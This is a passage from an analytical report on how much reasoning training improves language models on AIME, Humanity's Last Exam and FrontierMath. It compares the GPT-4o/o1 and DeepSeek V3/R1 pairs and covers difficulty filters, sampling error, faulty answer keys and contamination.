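R1 − V3 = (R1-Zero − V3-Base) − (V3 − V3-Base) + (R1 − R1-Zero)

The subtracted term is everything V3 gained after pretraining, including what it learned from an R1 model. The last term is the effect of the extra stages on R1. DeepSeek's results are enough to do this calculation for a handful of tests. MMLU-Pro has difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects, SimpleQA has short factual questions, and IFEval measures how well a model follows formatting instructions.

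| Test | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | R1 − V3 | R1-Zero − V3-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 40.6 | 62.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4 | 75.9 | 68.9 | 84.0 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| SimpleQA | 20.1 | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| IFEval | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 | −2.8 | −12.0 |

On AIME, V3 had already gained 23.6 points over V3-Base, so the usual comparison of R1 with V3 shows a gain about a third smaller than the gain from reinforcement learning on the base. Any competent instruction tuning would have produced some of those 23.6 points. A V3 that had never learned from an R1 would probably score between 15.6% and 39.2%, so R1's gain over it would be between 40.6 points, the published figure, and 64.2 points.

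This head start also explains why the DeepSeek pair shows a smaller gain than the OpenAI pair. In DeepSeek's comparison on AIME 2024, R1 scores 79.8%, about 41 points above V3, and o1 scores 79.2%, about 70 points above GPT-4o. The two reasoning models score almost the same, but GPT-4o, at 9.3%, is a much weaker control than V3, so the larger gain does not mean that OpenAI's method added far more.

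The pattern is the opposite on MMLU-Pro, where reinforcement learning alone raised V3-Base's score by only about 4.5 points, and R1 needed its later training stages to reach 84.0%. The 4.5-point gain is rough because DeepSeek tested V3-Base by giving it five worked examples and picking the answer option with the highest probability, whereas R1-Zero wrote out its reasoning. Still, the usual comparison does not obviously understate the effect of reinforcement learning on a broad test of knowledge. This finding is more relevant to Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many subjects, than to FrontierMath.

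R1's training in turn drew on V3. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 178,000 general examples, some of them from V3's supervised data, and used V3 to help rewrite the cold-start examples and judge answers. The effect of the shared examples largely cancels when one subtracts V3's score from R1's, because both models trained on them. It would not cancel in a comparison of R1 with V3-Base, where the difference would include the benefits of ordinary instruction tuning as well as those of reasoning training. V3-Base should therefore be compared with R1-Zero rather than R1.

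Another complaint is that V3-Base's pretraining text contained many answers that OpenAI's models had written. DeepSeek acknowledges this and says it collected the pages by ordinary web crawling and did not add such text on purpose. V3 and R1 both inherited the material, so it should not bias the difference between them much. V3-Base's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, so the answers must have come mainly from conventional models. But they may have made V3-Base better at producing the good attempts that reinforcement learning needs. If so, the same training might add less to a base of equal size pretrained without them.

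DeepSeek tested part of this worry on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released in August 2024, before any public reasoning model. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model that has never seen a reasoning model's work. However, Qwen's pretraining text may have contained answers from conventional models, and the experiment does not rule out that these helped.

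Test questions may also have leaked into the pretraining text. AIME 2024 took place before V3-Base's training data cutoff, and although DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions word for word, it admits that paraphrases could have survived. The 2025 competition took place after DeepSeek had released both models. On that test, V3 solved 3.3 of 15 problems on average (22%, down from 39.2% on the 2024 test), and R1 solved 11.3 (75%, down from 79.8%). GPT-4o and o1, whose training data ends before the 2024 competition, did slightly better in 2025 than in 2024. We would expect this pattern if V3 had partly recalled the 2024 problems, although 15 problems are too few to be sure. If it did, the 2024 test overstated V3's ability and understated R1's gain over V3, which was 41 points on the 2024 test and 53 points on the 2025 test.

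Another flaw in the comparison may instead inflate R1's gain. DeepSeek limited V3 to 8,192 tokens of output when it first tested the model, but allowed R1 32,768. V3's scores on AIME, MATH and GPQA are identical in DeepSeek's reports on the two models, which suggests that DeepSeek reused the old results. Any V3 answer that ran past 8,192 tokens would count as wrong. The effect is probably small, since even the distilled V2.5 averaged only about 1,500 tokens on MATH.

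On competition mathematics, then, most of these faults make R1's measured gain over V3 too small. Contamination of V3 is not evidence that reasoning training did little, since correcting for it would make the gain larger.

### Why V3-Base and R1-Zero make the cleaner pair

V3-Base and R1-Zero differ by a single documented training procedure. Neither was trained on supervised examples that another model wrote for that purpose, and their AIME scores come from the same training curve.

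Part of R1-Zero's gain may come from learning to answer questions at all, because V3-Base is not an assistant. This part seems small on AIME. V3-Base scored 15.6% before any training beyond pretraining, while GPT-4o, a finished product, scored 9.3% in DeepSeek's tests. A model that could not present an answer would have scored close to zero.

Testers rarely run V3-Base and R1-Zero on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek has released the parameters of both models, but they are hard to test. V3-Base continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, and R1-Zero follows formatting instructions even less well. On Aider-Polyglot, which requires a model to edit code in a prescribed format, R1-Zero completed 12.2% of the tasks and V3 completed 49.6%. R1-Zero could lose points on FrontierMath problems it had solved, because answers must be working Python functions. Humanity's Last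 Exam would suit it better because a language model grades the answers. The scores people quote for both tests are from V3 and R1.

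## What the pairs show on Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues tested both models in the OpenAI pair on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the 2,500 questions correctly and o1 answered 8.0%. R1 cannot read images, so it was tested on just the text-only questions. On those, R1 scored 8.5%, o1 7.8% and GPT-4o 2.3%. The results include no score for DeepSeek-V3, the control for R1, so the DeepSeek pair cannot be compared on this test.

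The table gives these scores and those of the other models tested. Some of the models were also used to choose the questions, as explained below.

| Model | Type | Helped choose the questions | Full set (%) | Text-only questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Conventional | Yes | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Grok 2 | Conventional | No | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Conventional | Yes | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Conventional | Yes | 4.6 | 4.6 |
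| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Reasoning | No | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | Reasoning | Yes | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | No | – | 8.5 |
| o3-mini (high) | Reasoning | No | – | 13.4 |

### Sampling error and the missing control

Another 2,500 questions of the same kind would have produced slightly different scores. The standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For GPT-4o this is √(0.027 × 0.973 / 2500), or 0.32 points, and for o1 it is 0.54 points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.32² + 0.54²), about 0.63 points. The gap of 5.3 points is more than eight times as large, so it is not sampling noise. In questions, GPT-4o got about 68 right and o1 about 200.

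This calculation treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions. This makes little difference, because the standard error would be at most 0.65 points, its value if the two models had no correct answer in common.

The table uses the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which may be a weaker control than the August version, but its score is so low that the choice of version cannot matter much. If the control had scored 4.6%, like the best conventional model in the table, o1 would still lead by 3.4 points, or about five standard errors.

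R1's 0.7-point lead over o1, by contrast, is smaller than its standard error of about 0.8 points. That estimate is based on the exam's 2,154 text-only questions, a count reported in *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025).

One can only guess at R1's gain over V3. xAI's Grok 2 is the closest stand-in for V3, because it is the only conventional model in the table that was not used to choose the questions. If V3 had matched Grok 2's 3.2%, R1 would have gained about 5 points, similar to o1's gain. But V3 had already learned from an R1 model and may have scored higher than Grok 2, which would make R1's gain smaller.

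A V3 score from another tester would be comparable with R1's 8.5% only if the tester used the text-only questions, the same edition of the exam and the same model to mark the answers. The edition matters because Phan and colleagues went on removing and correcting questions after the first release. In *MARS* (2025), a study that trained models to do research with a search engine, R1's score of 8.54% comes from the exam's official leaderboard, but GPT-4o rather than o3-mini marked the answers of the study's own models.

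### How the difficulty filter works

The makers of the exam tested each candidate question as follows:

1. A contributor entered a question with its reference answer, and several models tried it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted every question. Two more OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview (an early version of o1), also attempted the questions without images.
2. GPT-4o, now acting as marker, compared each answer with the reference answer.
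3. An exact-match question went forward only if every model had failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model had got it right, since that model might have guessed.
4. Human experts reviewed the questions that remained, in two rounds.

Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for example by changing the number of answer options.

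A simplified case with one screening model shows how this filter lowers a score. Suppose the model tries 100 candidate questions. It always solves 10, solves another 10 half the time and never solves the other 80, so its true accuracy is (10 + 5)/100, or 15%. The filter drops the 10 questions the model always solves and, on average, 5 of the 10 it solves half the time, which leaves about 85. On the finished test, the model can earn marks only on the 5 remaining uncertain questions, and it solves about half of them. It scores 2.5/85, or about 2.9%, although its ability has not changed.

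More generally, if the model solves question i with probability pᵢ, its score on the surviving questions will be about

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

A question that the model always solves or never solves adds nothing to the numerator. A screening model's score therefore comes entirely from questions it solves on some attempts but not others. Phan and colleagues also attribute the scores above zero to noise in how models generate answers, and they chose to leave such questions in rather than filter again.

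Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, could therefore matter. Humanity's Last Exam ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, but o1 runs only at temperature 1. If GPT-4o had also screened the questions at a low temperature, it would mostly have repeated its earlier failures, while o1 had a fresh chance at each question. This probably explains only a little of o1's lead, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were also screening models run at temperature 0, and both did better than GPT-4o.

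### What the filter does to each pair

In the OpenAI pair, both models screened the questions. A second invented example shows the effect. Suppose that a control and a reasoning model face 100 candidate questions that divide into four groups:

| Number of questions | Control solves them | Reasoning model solves them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Always | Always |
| 10 | Half the time | Always |
| 20 | Never | Half the time |
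| 60 | Never | Never |

The control's true accuracy is 15% and the reasoning model's is 30%. If only the control is used to screen the questions, 85 of 100 remain and the scores become 2.9% and 17.6%, so the gap hardly changes. If both models are used, 70 remain and the scores become 0% and 7.1%, so the gap falls by about half.

Filtering the questions shrinks the gap in points between the two models but raises the ratio of their scores. The reasoning model is twice as accurate as the control on the original candidates, but the control scores zero on the filtered test, which makes the ratio infinite. So o1's threefold lead over GPT-4o on Humanity's Last Exam means little as a ratio. The gap in points probably understates the gap on the questions contributors originally submitted.

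Neither DeepSeek model was used to screen questions, but both were tested on questions that GPT-4o, o1 and the other screening models failed. The filter therefore also lowers the DeepSeek models' scores to the extent that they can solve the same questions as the screening models. If R1 solved exactly the questions that o1 solves, with the same reliability, the filter would lower both scores equally.

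R1, which was not used in the filter, leads o1 by only 0.7 points. Among conventional models, Grok 2 was not used in the filter either, and it scored lower than two models that were. Being used in the filter does not seem to have lowered a model's score much relative to its peers. It may still have lowered the scores of all the models used, by a lot, compared with their scores on the original candidate questions.

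The filter also explains how a model can score below chance. The roughly 600 multiple-choice questions have at least five options each. If each had exactly five, blind guessing would get 120 right, or 4.8% of the whole exam. GPT-4o scored 2.7% overall. Because the filter keeps multiple-choice questions on which models usually pick a wrong option, a model that shares their misconceptions does worse than random guessing. Part of an improvement from 3% to 8% could therefore come from picking fewer of those wrong options, which is a real improvement but not necessarily a gain in expert knowledge.

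Phan and colleagues warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress". The 5.3-point gain for o1 is more than eight standard errors, so it is not due to chance. But it is a poor measure of how much better o1 is, because the filter removed most of the questions that either model answered reliably.

### Gains by subject

The gains in different subjects give a rough test of how reasoning training raises scores. If it taught only the skills it rewards, the gains should be largest in mathematics, programming and science and small in the humanities. The scores below are percentages of text-only questions answered correctly. The number of questions in each subject is inferred from these percentages. For example, every chemistry score is a whole-number percentage, which fits 100 questions.

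| Subject | Questions (approx.) | GPT-4o | o1 | o1 − GPT-4o | R1 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 980 | 2.3 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 18.6 |
| Physics | 200 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 15.3 |
| Computer science and AI | 225 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Biology and medicine | 220 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Chemistry | 100 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Engineering | 60 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 14.5 | 6.5 |
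| Humanities | 190 | 2.6 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| Other | 175 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 6.9 |

The smaller subjects are too noisy to interpret one at a time. In engineering, GPT-4o got one question right, o1 three and R1 nine. In chemistry, o1's 8-point lead comes from ten correct answers against two.

o1's gain is spread across the subjects and is slightly larger in the humanities than in mathematics. Mathematics makes up about 45% of the text-only questions and about 43% of o1's correct answers, close to GPT-4o's 44%. It makes up 63% of the correct answers from o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model.

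Outside mathematics, o1 and R1 each score about 8.1% and o3-mini about 9.1%, too close to distinguish. With physics also excluded, o3-mini falls to about 7.8%, slightly below the other two. Its overall lead therefore comes entirely from mathematics and physics, as one would expect from reinforcement learning on checkable problems. But no table of scores includes a control for o3-mini, so one can't tell how much of its 18.6% in mathematics came from the reasoning training.

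Working through a question at length may help a model recall and combine facts as well as calculate, which would explain why o1's gain is spread across subjects. Or o1 may know more than GPT-4o, which would happen if OpenAI had built it on a different base. The subject scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would make the gain an effect of method.

The filter could also have evened out o1's scores across subjects. It kept a text-only, exact-match question only if o1, o1-mini and o1-preview all failed it, so it removed the mathematics that this family of models solves reliably. If o1 was better at mathematics than at the humanities, the filter removed more of the questions it could answer in mathematics. This cannot explain most of o3-mini's lead over o1, though. Like o3-mini, R1 was not used in the filter, yet it scored 9.1% in mathematics, about half of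 o3-mini's score.

### Wrong reference answers

A model that answers correctly loses the mark when the reference answer is wrong. Outside estimates of the error rate are higher than the makers' 15.4%. The research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI tools to check the chemistry and biology answers against published papers. It found about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

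Phan and colleagues then reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health themselves, and estimated about 18%. They attribute much of the difference to method, since their review used several experts for each question and let the original contributor reply. Counting every question to which even one expert objected would have raised their figure to 25%. They add that some answers come from contributors' own unpublished experiments, which a literature search would not confirm. That is a reasonable defence of the contributors, but it also means outsiders cannot check those answers.

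The largest audit is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Chinese company Alibaba. Subject experts judged each question and answer, and several AI models attempted each question eight times as a further check. The auditors passed 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes. They corrected 1,143 others, using two independent teams of experts and a final adjudicator, and left the remaining 689 as uncertain. Some corrections concern only the written explanation that comes with an answer, which doesn't affect scores.

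Zhai and colleagues then ran recent models on the old and the corrected text-only questions. Their results include these:

| Model | Original exam (%) | Corrected exam (%) | Changed questions, before (%) | Changed questions, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

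The changed questions are those whose problem or answer the auditors corrected. For most models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, which implies that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a faulty problem or answer. The true share may be smaller, because AI models also proposed corrections to the experts. If the experts sometimes accepted a model's wrong answer, the corrected exam would favour models.

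The difficulty filter helps explain why so many reference answers are wrong. If the reference answer is wrong, every screening model that answers correctly counts as having failed, and the question gets through. If each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question and 3% had wrong reference answers, nearly all of those 2,100 questions would pass the filter. They would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. The reviewers were not expected to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes, so they would have missed many of these errors.

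These errors are unlikely to have created the gap between GPT-4o and o1. Suppose that a fraction e of the reference answers is wrong and that neither model ever matches a wrong answer. Each model's score, and therefore the gap, is then 1 − e times what it would be on the sound questions alone. With e at 15.4%, the measured gap of 5.3 points corresponds to 6.3 points on the sound questions. For errors to produce the gap, o1 would have to match wrong reference answers on about 130 more questions than GPT-4o. But the audited models score much lower on the faulty questions than on the rest.

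The chemistry and biology errors are easier to handle, because one can drop both subjects. On the remaining text-only questions, GPT-4o scores about 2.0% and o1 about 7.6%. The gap is 5.6 points, compared with 5.5 for all subjects.

Correcting the whole exam could still change the size of the gap, as it did for other models. When Zhai and colleagues compared scores on the original and corrected exams, Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 15.5 points to 11.8. They did not test GPT-4o, o1, V3 or R1, so the corrected gap for either pair is unknown. It would be very surprising if GPT-4o overtook o1, because it would have to gain over 5 points more than o1 from the corrections, and o1 is stronger on every other mathematics and science test described so far.

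The audit makes the comparison by subject less reliable than the overall one. Among the questions that did not pass the first check, the auditors could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities. They judged most of the others uncertain rather than wrong. The humanities gain, from 2.6% to 8.8%, is about 12 questions, and the auditors could not verify many of the humanities answers.

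### One network with thinking switched on and off

Later models are a better match for this exam, because they score far enough above zero for differences to mean something. Some of them also let a tester compare one set of parameters with thinking switched on and off, which removes any doubt about the shared base. DeepSeek's V4 models are the clearest case. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Each has a mode that answers directly and two that think first, High and Max. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), they scored as follows on Humanity's Last Exam without tools:

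| Model | No thinking (%) | High (%) | Max (%) | Max minus no thinking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 8.1 | 29.4 | 34.8 | 26.7 |
| V4-Pro | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 | 30.0 |

The gains are five to six times as large as o1's gain over GPT-4o, but they do not measure the effect of reasoning training, for the same reason as with the two modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek built both V4 models by training specialist networks with reinforcement learning, under different length limits for each mode, and then training a single network to imitate more than ten of them. The direct mode uses a network that has had all of this training, so it cannot substitute for the missing V3 score and is probably a stronger control than V3 would have been.

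DeepSeek also limited the context (the question and the response together) to 8,000 tokens in non-thinking mode, 128,000 in High and 384,000 in Max. In Max mode, V4-Pro received a different prompt, which asked it to prove its answer rigorously. The gain therefore includes the effects of the prompt and the token limit as well as the thinking.

Even so, the V4 results may help explain o1's gain in the humanities. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions that need little calculation, V4-Pro rose from 45.0% without thinking to 57.9% in Max mode, and V4-Flash rose from 23.1% to 34.1%. If longer thinking helps a model recall facts, o1 could have improved outside mathematics without a more knowledgeable base, so its gains across subjects are compatible with a shared base.

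The direct modes also show that the exam barely distinguishes between models at the bottom of its scale. V4-Pro has over five times as many parameters as V4-Flash and, without thinking, scored almost twice as high on the factual test. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, the two direct modes scored 7.7% and 8.1%, a difference well within sampling error. With thinking set to High, the larger base added 5 points. A conventional model's low score on this exam is therefore weak evidence that more pretraining would not help, which limits what GPT-4o's 2.7% can show about scale.

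V4 may also have seen some of the exam's 2,500 questions in training, because they have been public since 2025. Comparing two modes of one network largely removes this problem, since both modes would have learned the same answers, but some of the effect would remain if thinking makes those answers easier to recall. Comparing V4 with models from 2024 doesn't control for this exposure, because those models were trained before the questions were public.

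The other results from 2025 mix reasoning training with something else. *MARS* trained a small open model by reinforcement learning, without supervised examples. The trained model scored 7.38%, which is 3.86 points above its base and close to o1's 7.75% on the official leaderboard. But it could search the web and o1 could not, and the study used a different grader. This near match by a small model with a search engine is another reason not to treat scores of 7% or 8% as a measure of general ability.

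OpenAI's o3 scored 20.57% on the same leaderboard, 12.8 points above o1. If the two models shared a base, this would be evidence that further reasoning training kept producing gains, but the o3 released in April 2025 probably has a different base. The comparison also favours o3 because the benchmark's makers removed questions that o1 solved in screening and never tested the candidate questions on o3.

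Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4% without tools, the highest of the spring 2026 models listed in *DeepSeek-V4*, but newer models have probably scored higher.

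## What the pairs show on FrontierMath

FrontierMath avoids two of the faults that make Humanity's Last Exam hard to interpret. The FrontierMath paper describes no difficulty filter that removed problems certain models could solve. The problems also have answers, such as large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, that a blind guess would match less than 1% of the time. But conventional models solved so few of the problems that a gap between two models can depend on a handful of answers. For the DeepSeek pair, one of the two models has no score to compare.

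### The first scores, counted in problems

When Epoch AI announced the test in November 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported results for six models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, the early version of o1. All six could write and run Python code and had ample time to think, but each solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

These scores come from a version of the test dated October 2024. A version from late November had 180 problems, and the full base set later reached 300. A score under 2% means at most three problems solved if the October version also had 180, and at most five even if it had 300. GPT-4o and o1-preview therefore differed by at most five problems, and they may have solved the same ones.

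Epoch AI later tested more models on the 300 problems of Tiers 1 to 3, leaving out ten that it had published as samples. Our World in Data's *Share of expert-level FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) uses those results and includes the August and November versions of GPT-4o, the released o1 at its high setting, and DeepSeek-V3. It does not include DeepSeek-R1, and neither does the longer list in Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), which uses data from April 2026.

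The likely reason is that Epoch AI's set-up requires a model to call one tool to run code and another to submit its answer, and DeepSeek did not support tool calls in R1 at release. Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap, as they could on Humanity's Last Exam, because most of the FrontierMath problems are private. Epoch AI did test a later DeepSeek reasoning model, V3.2, but the connection to the company hosting it failed so often that Epoch AI used a random sample of only 100 problems. That makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large as it would be with 290. V3.2 also differs from V3 in more than reasoning training, so it cannot stand in for R1.

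### A test that counts only the problems on which two models differ

With so few correct answers, it matters which problems each model solved as well as how many. Suppose a control and a reasoning model attempt the same n problems. Let b be the number that only the reasoning model solves and c the number that only the control solves. The gap between their scores is

(b − c) / n

Problems that both models solve, or that neither solves, do not affect the gap. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, therefore ignores them. If the two models were equally good, each of the b + c remaining problems would be as likely to fall to one model as to the other, like a coin toss. When b is larger than c, the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one is

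p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, c)] / 2^(b + c)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k problems out of m. Researchers usually treat a difference as real if p is below 0.05.

If c is 0, the formula reduces to 2/2^b. Five problems that only the reasoning model solves give p = 0.0625, and six give 0.031. For p to fall below 0.05, a reasoning model therefore needs to solve at least six problems that its control does not, however large the test is.

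The following counts are invented. Suppose that the control solves 5 of 290 problems (1.7%) and the reasoning model solves 14 (4.8%). The result depends on how many problems they have in common:

| Both solve | Only the reasoning model solves (b) | Only the control solves (c) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 11 | 2 | 0.022 |
| 0 | 14 | 5 | 0.064 |

Every row has the same two scores, but only the first two rows pass. The standard error used earlier for Humanity's Last Exam cannot distinguish these cases, because it uses only the scores. A real pair is likely to be closer to the first row, since the few problems a weak model can solve are probably among the easiest.

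### Which pairs pass

The November 2024 results cannot show a significant difference between GPT-4o and o1-preview, whatever their exact scores were. Each model solved at most five problems, so the split most favourable to o1-preview is five to none, which gives p = 0.0625. Both models scored under 2%, so any improvement was too small for the test to detect, and o1-preview may still have been better at mathematics.

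The answer for GPT-4o and the released o1 depends on their results on the 290 problems. The table shows how many of these o1 must solve to pass.

| Problems GPT-4o solves | o1 must solve, if it solves all of GPT-4o's | o1 must solve, if they have none in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 (2.1%) | 6 (2.1%) |
| 2 | 8 (2.8%) | 10 (3.4%) |
| 5 | 11 (3.8%) | 15 (5.2%) |

If GPT-4o stayed under 2%, any o1 score of 5.2% or more would pass regardless of the overlap. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, Mark Chen said that every model then available scored below 2%. That would include o1, released earlier that month, and would put the pair near or below the passing threshold. But he may have been repeating the November results, which covered o1-preview but not o1.

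Epoch AI's database records the score for each question as well as the average, and the per-question scores are enough to run McNemar's test. Epoch AI could publish b and c, the counts of problems that only one of the two models solved, for any pair without revealing the problems.

The gap between GPT-4o and the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 easily passes the significance test. Epoch AI measured o3 at about 10%, or roughly 29 of the 290 problems. Suppose GPT-4o solved five problems and, in the least favourable case, o3 solved none of those five. Then o3 alone solved 29 problems and GPT-4o alone solved five, which gives p of about 0.00004. However, this o3 probably has a different base from GPT-4o, so the result shows that o3 is better but not that reasoning training made it better.

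No verdict is possible for DeepSeek-V3 and R1 until someone tests R1.

### Conditions that change a score

McNemar's test assumes that both models worked under the same conditions. Even on Epoch AI's own tests, this is only partly true.

The current limit of 1,000,000 tokens per problem covers both input and output, and a model that reaches 660,000 has to submit an answer. Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were exceeding it more and more often, so earlier models had about 100,000 tokens. It then retested some recent, high-performing models, a description that fits neither GPT-4o nor o1. A tight limit hurts a model that reasons at length more than one that answers briefly, so the old limit may have made o1's gain look too small.

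Epoch AI's prompt advises the model to start with a high-level plan, summarise its findings periodically and check that its answer meets the problem's requirements. Reasoning models tend to do these things without being asked, so the advice may help a conventional model more. The Python tool could also help the conventional model more, for example by letting it search for an answer it cannot derive. Either effect would reduce the measured gain, but nobody has measured them for these pairs. Epoch AI used different code for the November 2024 results, so those scores are not directly comparable with later ones.

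Failed connections can distort comparisons when scores are low. Since November 2025, Epoch AI has accepted a run even if up to 2% of the problems fail. That allows five failures among the 290 problems, and GPT-4o, which scored under 2%, could have solved at most five. In an earlier test of a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI marked 21 problems wrong because the connection kept failing. At the model's score of 10%, it would have solved about two of them. A paired test should leave out any problem that one of the models never properly attempted.

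Results also vary between runs of the same model. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in OpenAI's web application and six in Epoch AI's standard set-up. It solved eight different problems across the two runs, so each run included two that the other missed. McNemar's test correctly treats this two-to-two split as no evidence of a difference, but the split shows how easily one model can appear to solve a few problems that another cannot.

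Counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds raises the score further. If a model has probability q of solving a problem in one attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt (q = 0.1), it has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Scores for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting varied widely with the test setup. It scored 11% in Epoch AI's test. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay on a discussion forum, it scored 20% with eight attempts and 32% with a Python tool. The tool cannot explain the whole gap between 11% and 32%, because Epoch AI also lets models run Python. The high-scoring run probably used much more thinking time as well.

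Taking GPT-4o's score from one of these set-ups and o3-mini's from another could give a gain of anywhere from about 9 to more than 30 points.

### The two scores of o3

OpenAI's o3 is the best-known example. In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, at a time when most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. In April 2025, after o3's public release, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%.

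| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Prerelease o3 | Released o3 |
| Score | Over 25% | About 10% |
| Problems in the set | 180 | 290 |
| Problems solved | More than 45 | About 29 |
| Thinking time | Very high, according to Chen | Epoch AI's standard limit |

Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's test. It suggests the difference may be due to OpenAI using a more powerful internal scaffold (the software that runs the model and its tools), more compute at test time, or a different set of problems.

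Arithmetic suggests that the choice of problems cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose that the 180 older problems are all among the 300 and that the released o3 solved 29 of the 290 private ones. Even if all 29 were among the older problems, o3 would have solved 16% of the older set. Even if the ten published problems were also in that set and o3 solved them all, its score would rise to about 22%. The rest of the gap must come from the model, the compute or the scaffold.

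OpenAI's December announcement also included a lower o3 score of about 10% or less, which is close to Epoch AI's result. The released model could have been roughly as good as the prerelease one under ordinary settings. But ARC Prize reported that the two were different models, so the similar scores do not prove that compute alone caused the difference. In BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, an OpenAI representative calls the released version a better product and says users will get answers faster.

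According to the same article, o3-mini at its high setting outperformed o3 on FrontierMath. By Epoch AI's figures, the difference is about three problems (32 against 29), well within sampling error.

Estimates of o3's gain from reasoning training differ by more than 15 points, depending on which o3 score is used. Against a GPT-4o score of 2%, the gain is about 23 points by OpenAI's higher figure and about 8 by Epoch AI's. Only Epoch AI's figure comes from an independent test of a public model under published conditions.

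The higher figure, 25%, also led Glazer, one of the test's main developers, to expect that o3 would easily win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The essay argues that this was an overreaction, since o3-mini did about as well on FrontierMath with a Python tool but came nowhere near gold at the olympiad. FrontierMath gives credit only for a correct final answer, whereas the olympiad requires a proof. DeepSeek also left proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning, so gains on FrontierMath may not carry over to mathematics in general.

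### OpenAI's access to the problems

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and owns them. It can see all the problem statements, and all the solutions except those to a holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI also has the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems.

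Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's funding when it announced FrontierMath. It needed OpenAI's consent to disclose it, which it received shortly before o3 was announced, and it explained the terms of access only later. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a statement from Epoch AI that the two organisations have a verbal agreement not to use the material for training. OpenAI has also said that it did not use any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

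That second assurance matters because a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by using scores to choose between versions of a model or by selecting training problems that resemble the test. As Epoch AI describes it, the verbal agreement covers only training. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders cannot verify that it was kept.

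Subtracting GPT-4o's score from o1's would not remove such an advantage. OpenAI released the May and August versions of GPT-4o before the test was public, and o1 and o3 came later. If OpenAI had used the problems, the reasoning models would have been more likely to benefit, and the benefit would look like an effect of reasoning training. Even a small benefit could matter, because solving ten more of the 290 problems adds 3.4 points. The low score of o1-preview suggests that it had no such help, but is little evidence about o3.

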